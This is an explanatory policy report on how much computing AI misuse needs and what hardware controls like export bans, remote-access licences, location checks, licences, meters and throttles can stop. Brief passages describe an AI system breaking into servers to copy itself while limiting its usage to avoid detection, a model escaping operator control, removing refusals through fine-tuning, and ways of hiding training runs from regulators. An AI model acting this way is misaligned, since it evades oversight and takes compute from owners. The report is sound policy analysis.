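# What hardware-level compute controls can and cannot prevent in the misuse of AI

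## AI chips, and how much computing a dangerous use needs

Hardware-level compute controls are rules and devices that limit who can get advanced AI chips, how many they can get, where the chips may be located and what the chips may compute. Export bans are the best-known kind. Others, some of which are still only proposals, include checks on a chip's location and licences that a chip needs to keep working. Governments have several motives for these controls, including military rivalry, commercial rivalry and the prevention of misuse. Misuse here means intentional harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon.

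Whether a control can prevent a misuse depends heavily on how much computing that misuse takes. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of times as much computing as adjusting a small one, so rough arithmetic is enough to tell most cases apart.

### Models, chips and three stages of work

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. To produce an answer, a computer splits the user's text into tokens (fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word), uses the weights to calculate a likely next token, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and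 the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the resulting spread as irreversible.

Almost all of the computing in AI is multiplication and addition. Each of these operations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much computing a task takes. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. "Compute" means this processing, or the capacity to do it. An ordinary processor can do these calculations, but slowly. An advanced AI chip is much faster because it does a vast number of them in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, is a common reference point for comparison.

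AI models use compute at three stages. Training produces the model's weights from an enormous body of text or other data. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a little more data, perhaps to add a skill or to remove its habit of refusing harmful requests. Inference is running the model. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper on regulating compute, training and serving an advanced model typically involves tens of thousands of chips, though a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen. The paper also says that adjustments after the main training need much less compute than the training itself. Most of the world's AI compute goes to inference because so many people use the models. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its own AI workload.

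### Why compute looks governable

Data, algorithms and weights are information, which is easy to copy and hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating chips because they are physical objects, which makes them detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users cannot both have the same second of its time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory, whereas a research team's talent cannot be measured this way. The paper's fourth reason is that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a rule needs to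 reach only a handful of suppliers.

These advantages are real for large amounts of compute but shrink quickly as the amount falls, as power use shows. An Nvidia system with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, according to the same paper, a machine with 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as a town uses. A single H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts by the same ratio, roughly what an electric heater uses and too little for a satellite or grid operator to notice.

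Few actors use AI chips in large numbers. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. The number has presumably grown since then, but a regulator could still keep a register of such buyers. A register of everyone with one capable graphics card would cover millions of households.

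Even when observers can see a large data centre, they may not know what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts, so a sizeable model can be trained in a facility that looks unremarkable from outside. Where laws in the European Union and the United States have set thresholds in FLOP, regulators have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

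### From a chip's rating to useful work

Export rules need one number for the power of a chip. The US number is total processing performance, or TPP, and its definition is in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold in the 2023 text. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers also scores 4,800. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length keeps that extra speed from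 inflating the score. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros, which makers often include in their advertised figures, does not count. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips did not change these technical parameters, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

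That rule requires a licence when covered chips will give companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the National Law Review (2026). TechCrunch equated this with about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 therefore has a TPP of about 16,000. Dividing by 16 bits gives a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion, or 10¹⁵, FLOP per second.

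Real jobs always run below the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For a well-run training job, 40 per cent of the peak is a fair assumption, so the estimates below use 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for one H100.

TPP does not account for memory. A chip may calculate quickly but hold too little of a model, or read the weights too slowly, to be much use for running it. US regulators partly allowed for this in a January 2026 rule that eased the review of some exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). The rule capped both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

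### Three rules of thumb

Engineers estimate the needs of a model with three approximations:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP.
- Running a model takes about 2 × active parameters, in FLOP, for each token.
- Holding a model in memory takes parameters × bytes per parameter.

The rule for running has a factor of 2 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This second step takes about twice as much computing as the first, so the factor for training is 6. The word "active" is needed because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Such a model runs fast for its size, but all of its weights must still be in memory. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the active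 and total counts are equal.

Too little memory can prevent a model from running at all, while slow chips only reduce how much it can do in a day. A user who is short of memory can get around this by dividing the model among several chips or by storing each weight less precisely. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

All three rules ignore the extra computation that very long inputs require and the memory that a running model needs for the conversation in progress. An estimate within a factor of two or three is usually good enough, because the cases differ by much more than that.

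### Three cases

Suppose first that an actor trains a leading model from scratch using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the training rule gives for 2 trillion active parameters and about 42 trillion tokens. One H100 at the assumed speed does 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so finishing in that time takes about 145,000 H100s. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw about 185 megawatts before cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The number of chips depends on the assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make the chips fit in an office. The number halves if the actor trains for 200 days or has chips twice as fast, and it rises to about 193,000 if the chips reach 30 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40. These figures exclude failed runs and preliminary experiments.

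The second actor starts from an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and wants to fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels. The training rule gives 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 can do that in 75 minutes, but a few hours is more realistic, since small jobs use the chip less efficiently and people rarely succeed at the first attempt. Adjusting every weight would require more than one chip, because it means storing several extra numbers for each weight. That takes perhaps 16 bytes per parameter in all, or 480 gigabytes, which would fill six H100s with 80 gigabytes each. One chip is enough if the actor freezes the original weights, which fill 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and trains a small add-on instead, a common way to save memory.

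Finally, someone may only want to run the same 30-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 15 gigabytes and loses some quality. It fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with room left for the conversation. Each token needs 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which such a card can easily handle. Memory bandwidth limits the speed for a single user, because the card must read all 15 gigabytes for every token it generates. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 67 tokens per second, or a page of text in ten seconds.

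The same arithmetic helps explain legal thresholds set in FLOP. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

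| Task or threshold | FLOP | H100s needed, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each |
|---|---|---|
| Leading training run (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 for 100 days |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 for 100 days |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 for 100 days |
| Former US threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 29 for 100 days |
| Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 for 75 minutes |
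| One answer of 10,000 tokens from that model | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 for 1.5 seconds |

A small company or a university department could afford the 29 chips needed to train the biological model, so a control designed to catch purchases of thousands of chips would miss a model that US officials thought worth reporting. The 750 H100s at the remote-access threshold would need about 53 years for the leading training run, but less than four days for the biological model.

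### One good answer, or ten thousand agents

The amount of inference a misuse needs depends on whether the harm comes from the quality of one output or the quantity of many. Someone stuck at one step of a dangerous project may need only a single correct explanation, and a 10,000-token answer takes almost no computing to produce, as the last row of the table shows. If that person can use a model able to give the answer, a shortage of chips will not stop them. If a company hosts the model, they need only an account, not an AI chip, and the safeguards that matter are the company's own. Chip controls can still help earlier, by keeping a hostile developer from training such a model.

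*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for regulating compute, treats the amount of compute used in deployment as only a rough guide to a model's impact, because some inferences and some users carry far more risk than others.

A weaker model can sometimes compensate by making many attempts, from which the user picks the best. This takes more computing than a single attempt, but the amount is still modest. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each on the 30-billion-parameter model take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four hours on one H100. Knowing which attempt is right is harder. Someone looking for a software flaw can often test the candidates automatically, but someone without expertise in a laboratory science mostly can't do the same for candidates in that field.

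Other harms need a large volume of output from the start. An operation might run 10,000 AI agents at once (models that work through tasks over many steps using software tools), each generating 50 tokens per second. If the model has 30 billion active parameters, the agents need 3 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second, or 75 H100s. With 300 billion, they need 750, which is also the US remote-access threshold. Both figures are probably too low, perhaps by several times, because agents also have to process long inputs and chips seldom reach 40 per cent of their peak when serving a model. A limit on chips directly constrains such an operation, because with half the chips it would have to run half as many agents or run them more slowly.

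However, a small number of chips can produce a large volume of output if given enough time. One chip working for 75 days does as much as 75 chips working for a day, so an operation can slowly build up a large stock of deceptive messages on modest hardware. Chip limits are therefore most effective against operations that need many copies of a capable model running at once, such as those that must overwhelm defenders in an afternoon.

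The chips can also belong to many owners. Once a developer has released a model's weights, thousands of people can each run a copy at home, and their combined use may be large without any data centre to inspect. Computing power can also be stolen. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim considered an AI system that breaks into servers to run more copies of itself, and thought data centres had a fair chance of noticing. Servers have limited capacity and operators keep them busy, so the intruding copies would displace jobs that somebody is waiting for. He compared this to hidden cryptocurrency miners, which people discovered because their computers had slowed down. Some people who wrote miners responded by limiting them to a fifth of the processor. A thief who did the same might escape notice, but could run fewer copies.

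### What to ask of a control, in order

Someone judging a control can take the questions below in order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly is the harm, and which steps on the pathway to it (the route from an actor's intention to the damage) need AI? If none does, a chip control has nothing to act on.
2. Does a model that can do those steps already exist, and could the actor get at it by download, by theft or through an ordinary account? If so, the cost of training it no longer stands in the way.
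3. What does the actor still have to do: train, fine-tune or only run a model? Estimate the FLOP and the memory for that stage, and write down the assumptions.
4. Does the harm need one good answer or a large volume of output? If volume, must it all come at once?
5. Which hardware could supply that amount, counting older chips, gaming cards, rented machines and stolen time, and how much of it does the control reach?
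6. If the control does block the actor, what would they do instead, and how much harm would the substitute cause?
7. How long will these answers hold? The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and Pilz and colleagues give an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

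## Hardware controls and what each can block

Controls on AI chips range from rules about who may buy them to proposed devices that would control which programs a chip can run. Controls that reach further into a chip's operation could in principle stop more kinds of misuse, but almost none exist yet. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, surveyed the hardware mechanisms that policy papers had proposed since 2022 and merged them into 20. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify their owners' claims about them, and seven enforce limits.

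Ansari graded the readiness of each, adapting the nine-level scale that engineers use for new technology:

- Currently deployable (levels 7 to 9): a production system or functional prototype exists.
- Near-term (levels 4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering but no new research.
- Requires R&D (levels 2 and 3): the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative (level 1): nobody has a clear way to build it.

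The mechanisms that a treaty between mistrustful states would need most are the least mature. They include on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough to matter, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

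| Control | Ansari's grade, April 2026 | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of sale | Currently deployable | Yes |
| Control of remote access | Currently deployable (refusing customers); near-term (identity checks) | Yes, for large customers from certain countries |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardened hardware | Partly, through an Nvidia software tool |
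| Renewable operating licences | Requires R&D | No |
| Metering and caps | Requires R&D | No |
| Limits on linking chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term outside it | No |
| Approved models only | No separate grade; the processor it would need requires R&D | No |

### Denial of sale

Denying a sale requires no special feature in the chip. An exporter applies for a licence, and officials refuse it if the buyer or destination is unacceptable. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it had permission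 to ship to China, but it earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

Denial works best against a buyer who needs many of the newest chips, such as a hostile developer planning the 145,000-chip training run in the earlier example. It does nothing about chips already sold. Export rules also don't cover sales inside the United States, so a domestic criminal who wants one H100 needs only the money to buy it.

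When denial fails, the evidence usually appears late and elsewhere, when customs officers seize a shipment or a chip turns up in the wrong country. Ansari describes research that looks for smuggling routes by checking trade records for mismatches between exports and imports through an intermediary country. These mismatches can point to a route, but only after the chips have been shipped.

### Control of remote access

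A company that cannot buy chips can rent time on someone else's. US officials previously considered supplying computing capacity a service outside the export rules because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to guidance quoted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending covered chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 750 H100s, to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA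 lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 embargoed countries. Officials decide applications case by case, and data centres that already supply this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold covers one data centre or several that share work, and it counts access through intermediaries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that takes on such a customer later must apply at that point, even though its chips arrived long before. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that renting chips to train models for these companies also requires a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an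 exception for companies headquartered in the US.

The bureau gives misuse as one of its reasons, naming weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the rule applies according to a company's nationality and the size of its rental, so it doesn't cover an extremist group in Europe, however much the group rents. The threshold is also high for anything short of a leading model, and a customer renting just below it could train the biological model from the earlier table in under four days.

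Two other provisions limit what the rule can do about misuse. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, so somebody has to check that chips rented for this purpose are really used for it. It also formally removes an earlier control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The US government never enforced that control, but a restricted company with finished weights could skip training its own model.

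Enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers. The clearest warning sign is an operator that cannot or will not say who owns the companies it serves, and the exporter must resolve this before shipping. A careful evader is harder to detect, because a large training run can be split into smaller jobs that look unrelated. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could be disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Providers that do not share records would have trouble connecting them.

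The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's lawyers say it appears to expand the bureau's authority, and note that the bureau had supported a bill to grant such authority. Congress may settle the question, since Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills now attached to the annual defence bill, contains provisions on remote access.

### Location verification

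A location check tests whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

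If a chip replies within 2 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is near a landmark but poor at finding one that has left. It also works only if the secret key has stayed inside the chip.

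Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

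Nvidia already has a version of this in use, called Fleet Intelligence. It runs on a data centre's servers and sends readings to a service that Nvidia operates. It judges location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool from "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the single leading training run would use. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and disclosed no penalty for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

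Location checks can deter a buyer from reselling chips abroad, but, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) stresses, they do not reveal who is using a chip that has stayed in place. For example, someone planning a cyberattack from a properly registered data centre in Kuala Lumpur would pass every location check.

A smuggled chip stops responding or responds too slowly, which gives inspectors a prompt warning. But broken chips also stop responding. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips are offline for ordinary reasons, inspectors have 1,000 unresponsive chips to explain and could easily miss a few dozen smuggled ones among them. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites.

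### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether a buyer has diverted them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved its inclusion in the final bill, and Eastland's unnamed sources said he was the last lawmaker who needed to agree. The Act is therefore in the negotiated package but is not yet law. Congress had yet to publish the final text and vote on it, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

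The Act may require less technology than its supporters suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Eastland's sources said that the three chip bills had changed little in the final negotiations. Under the committee's text, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, hardware or a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises, so the department could satisfy the Act without any chip reporting its location. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspectors who arrive on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to move things. The department could meet that objection by making surprise visits.

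### Proving compliance and forcing it

Knowing where an illegally transferred chip is does not stop it from working. The controls that could stop it mostly depend on some version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed second processor that would be sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitor the data going in and out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British government's research agency ARIA, examines what states could do with it.

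Aarne and Petrie distinguish verification from enforcement. With verification alone, the owner can run anything, but the device can prove to others what it ran. A government that objects to what the proof shows, or receives no proof, has to respond in some other way, such as by stopping further sales. They acknowledge that this is a weakness because the people most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to care about sanctions. With enforcement, the device itself prevents forbidden work from running.

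The number of chips that carry the device matters as much. A government could require it only on chips that go to doubtful buyers or countries, which Aarne and Petrie call targeted use, but a malicious actor would then look for a chip without one. If every new data-centre chip carried the device, even a stolen chip would be limited, although older chips and small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain. Aarne and Petrie expect this remainder to matter little because malicious actors would not have the weights of powerful models. That holds only for models whose developers keep the weights secret.

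Tampering is the obvious way such a device could fail. Ansari sorts the likely attackers into three groups: companies avoiding fees or reports, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Existing security features could in principle be enough against the companies. Well-funded groups could carry out selective physical attacks. States can take individual chips apart in specialist laboratories, but doing this to thousands would be prohibitively expensive. Ansari therefore asks only that tampering cost the weaker attackers more than compliance and leave evidence when a state does it.

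That standard suits the control of huge training runs, but it is much less reassuring where one chip is enough. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might let an attacker copy a powerful model out of the protected system. They suggest that inspectors test a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone slips *n* bad devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 bad devices but only 1 per cent for ten.

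### Renewable operating licences

A chip with an operating licence stops working when the licence expires, unless it receives a renewal signed by the issuing authority in a way the chip can check. Unlike a location check, this can stop a thief from using the chip, but only if the authority learns of the theft and withholds the renewal. A misuser whom the authority has no reason to suspect will keep receiving licences.

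The protection depends heavily on what happens to the chip at expiry. A RAND proposal that Ansari describes would reduce the chip to 1 per cent of its performance. The leading training run would then take 27 years instead of 100 days, but the 75-minute fine-tuning job would take only about five days, which a patient attacker could wait out. A stricter design by Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry, and the chip stops working when the blocks do.

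A licence scheme can fail in two ways. If someone defeats the licence check, the chip keeps running, and the authority may notice only that renewal requests have stopped. If the authority's licensing service breaks down, honest users lose the use of their chips and will complain within hours. Longer licences make the second failure rarer but give a thief more time to use a stolen chip before its licence expires.

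### Metering, caps and throttling

A meter counts the FLOP a chip performs, and a cap stops the chip when the count reaches a set figure. This would take little circuitry. Petrie's security blocks, which could also do this job, need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters for FLOP and memory use, but its designers included them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control that an owner wants to defeat.

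Metering each chip separately cannot distinguish a leading training run from ordinary research. In the leading training run, each of the 145,000 chips performs 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days, the same amount as a single chip running at full capacity for 100 days in a university laboratory. A useful cap must therefore count the combined work of all the chips that cooperate. The fine-tuning job uses only 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one two-thousandth of that amount. A cap low enough to stop it would cut off every honest user after 75 minutes at full capacity. Ansari cites research by Puri that similarly concluded that lowering the limits to catch small, dangerous models would disrupt many academic and business uses.

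*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, July 2026) proposes slowing chips by degrees instead of stopping them. The mechanism restricts the fast memory on the chip while a model is running. Different restrictions affect the two phases of a language model's work, reading the input and writing the answer. Cutting the shared fast memory to one-eighth of its size slowed reading by 80 per cent but hardly affected writing. Increasing that memory's delay eightfold slowed writing by 80 per cent, with almost no change in reading speed.

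The speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the extra circuitry was negligible. These results come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. The team has not built the mechanism into a real one. They worry mainly about a model that escapes its operators' control, though they also consider malicious people. They assume that neither the model nor these people can alter the chip's circuits, and they leave others to work out how to detect when a slowdown is needed.

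An 80 per cent cut in speed would shrink the operation in the earlier example from 10,000 agents on 75 H100s to 2,000, which could well save a defender. The single dangerous answer would take 7.5 seconds of one chip's time instead of 1.5, a delay too short to protect anyone.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, so a regulator could limit the connections between them. The US government once asked for comments on limiting traffic to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, while those inside the group would communicate at full speed. The limit is intended to permit ordinary work but make it impractical to connect enough chips to train a leading model.

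Developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case synchronising the machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody knows whether the approach will keep up with them. But Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would stop leading training runs and still allow other scientific computing. If such a limit failed, regulators might find out only when somebody released a model it should have prevented.

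A limit on links between chips would not affect most misuse of finished models. Fine-tuning a small model on one chip requires no such links, and an operation with thousands of agents can run each copy of the model on its own chip or small group of chips.

### Chips that run only approved models

Under the furthest-reaching proposal, the authority would list what a chip may do, instead of the usual list of what it must not do. The sealed processor would check that each model is approved and run it only with the approved safeguards switched on. No data-centre chip works this way, though games consoles similarly make it hard for owners to run software of their choice.

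A chip that runs only approved models would block much that the other controls miss. Its owner could not run a model with the safeguards removed, even on a single chip for one answer. But it would not stop a harmful use that the approved model fails to recognise, and an attacker could still use an unrestricted chip. It would also be nearly useless for research, since a new model would not be on the approved list. The approving body would have to either accept long delays or approve models without checking them properly. Failures would be hard to spot from outside, because the chip cannot distinguish a harmful request to an approved model from any other.

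### Can a chip recognise malice?

Aarne and Petrie think a chip is unlikely to be able to block only harmful computations, because malice usually lies in how somebody uses a result, not in the computation itself. In their example, a system's owner and an attacker can run the same model on the same code and get the same list of vulnerabilities, which the owner wants to repair and the attacker wants to exploit. A trusted third party could tell these uses apart, but it would have to learn who was asking and why, and would gain a good deal of power over them.

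Aarne and Petrie also list rules that could still help, but these mostly don't undermine the argument. Location locks and operating licences concern who has the chip, and a ban on large unauthorised training runs concerns the size of the run. Rules on approved models shift the judgement to the people who write the safeguards, who still have to decide how to handle vulnerability searches.

One suggestion is that a device might detect and block some particularly risky kinds of biological data, perhaps with fairly simple software. This rule would depend on the content of the computation, but it would not detect malice, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may process the same data and the device would block both.

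It could be workable if there are few legitimate users. Suppose that 2,000 laboratories worldwide have a good reason to process the data in question. A regulator could check every one of them and issue exemptions, and a blocked user without an exemption would deserve a closer look. No regulator could vet the tens of millions of programmers who have a good reason to search for software flaws. Aarne and Petrie's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A chip cannot recognise bad intentions, but it might block a whole category of work if the category is easy to recognise and has few legitimate users. Biological data may meet both conditions, though Aarne and Petrie say only that detection "might be feasible".

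### A market test: Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia tried limiting one type of work on its gaming cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying cards it wanted to sell to gamers. It had a separate product line for mining. The RTX 3060, which went on sale in late February, had a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining, then a popular use for such cards, and cut the mining speed by about half.

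The limiter on the first cards lasted less than three weeks, because Nvidia accidentally released software without the restriction. In May 2021 it introduced a stronger limiter on new cards across most of its range. By August, miners were getting about 70 per cent of full speed from these cards, and by May 2022 they were getting all of it. The contest ended that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

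Mining was in some respects an easy case for a use limit. It repeats a distinctive calculation endlessly, so Nvidia could recognise it without knowing anyone's intentions, and the company had a strong financial interest in making the limit work. But the cards had no tamper-resistant enclosure, and a very large number of owners stood to profit from defeating the limit. A data-centre chip with flexHEG would be harder to attack and would have fewer owners. However, once somebody had found a way round Nvidia's limiter, everyone else could download it, and the same could happen to any limit that depends on shared software. The stronger limiter slowed miners somewhat for about a year, so it had some value, but it would have been unsuitable for a safeguard that could not be allowed to fail.

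### The objection that these features are backdoors

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post opposing backdoors and kill switches in chips. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government access and turned out to have serious flaws. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, also raised the backdoor objection in a paper that year. Buyers worry about backdoors too. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

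The objection applies more strongly to some controls than to others. A location check that only answers a timed challenge doesn't let anyone stop the chip, though it reveals something about the owner and adds code that could contain mistakes. A licence that lapses unless an outside authority consents to renew it is a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules, which bind every user, from discretionary enforcement, which lets somebody restrict a particular user's chips more or less at will. A buyer in a country that has poor relations with the United States can more easily accept fixed rules.

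Aarne and Petrie also offer technical answers to the fear of hidden flaws. Engineers could publish the design for anyone to examine, and rival states could develop it jointly and demand a reason for each choice. Or each of two blocs could build its own security processor to the same specification, with the device locking if their outputs disagreed. One bloc's backdoor would be useless without the other's help. In their illustration, duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. They take the suspicion seriously, mentioning long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They also accept that physical defences are harder to verify than software.

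Nvidia's own actions have weakened the industry's separate claim that chip tracking might not be technically possible. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Newsroom America relays an *MIT Technology Review* report that Nvidia had privately told the Act's Democratic sponsor, Bill Foster, that his tracking requirements were workable. Within weeks of that report, Nvidia was requiring overseas customers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Its change of position does not settle the security argument about off-switches, which the tool does not appear to contain.

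Even a perfectly secure off-switch would leave open the question of who controls it. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shutdown, because it would give the few states that produce advanced chips power over everyone who imports them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch a reactor off. Several proposals would require a group of governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement. It would also be slower than a switch controlled by one government, and a stolen chip would keep working while the group deliberated.

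## Dangerous uses that depend on many advanced chips

Four misuses might need more computing power than an attacker could easily get without restricted chips: training a leading model where no regulator can see it, using a capable model to run thousands of agents for cyberattacks, analysing the messages or video of a whole population, and developing military AI. But in most of these, only part of the work needs thousands of chips, and an attacker may be able to skip that part.

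### Training a leading model in secret

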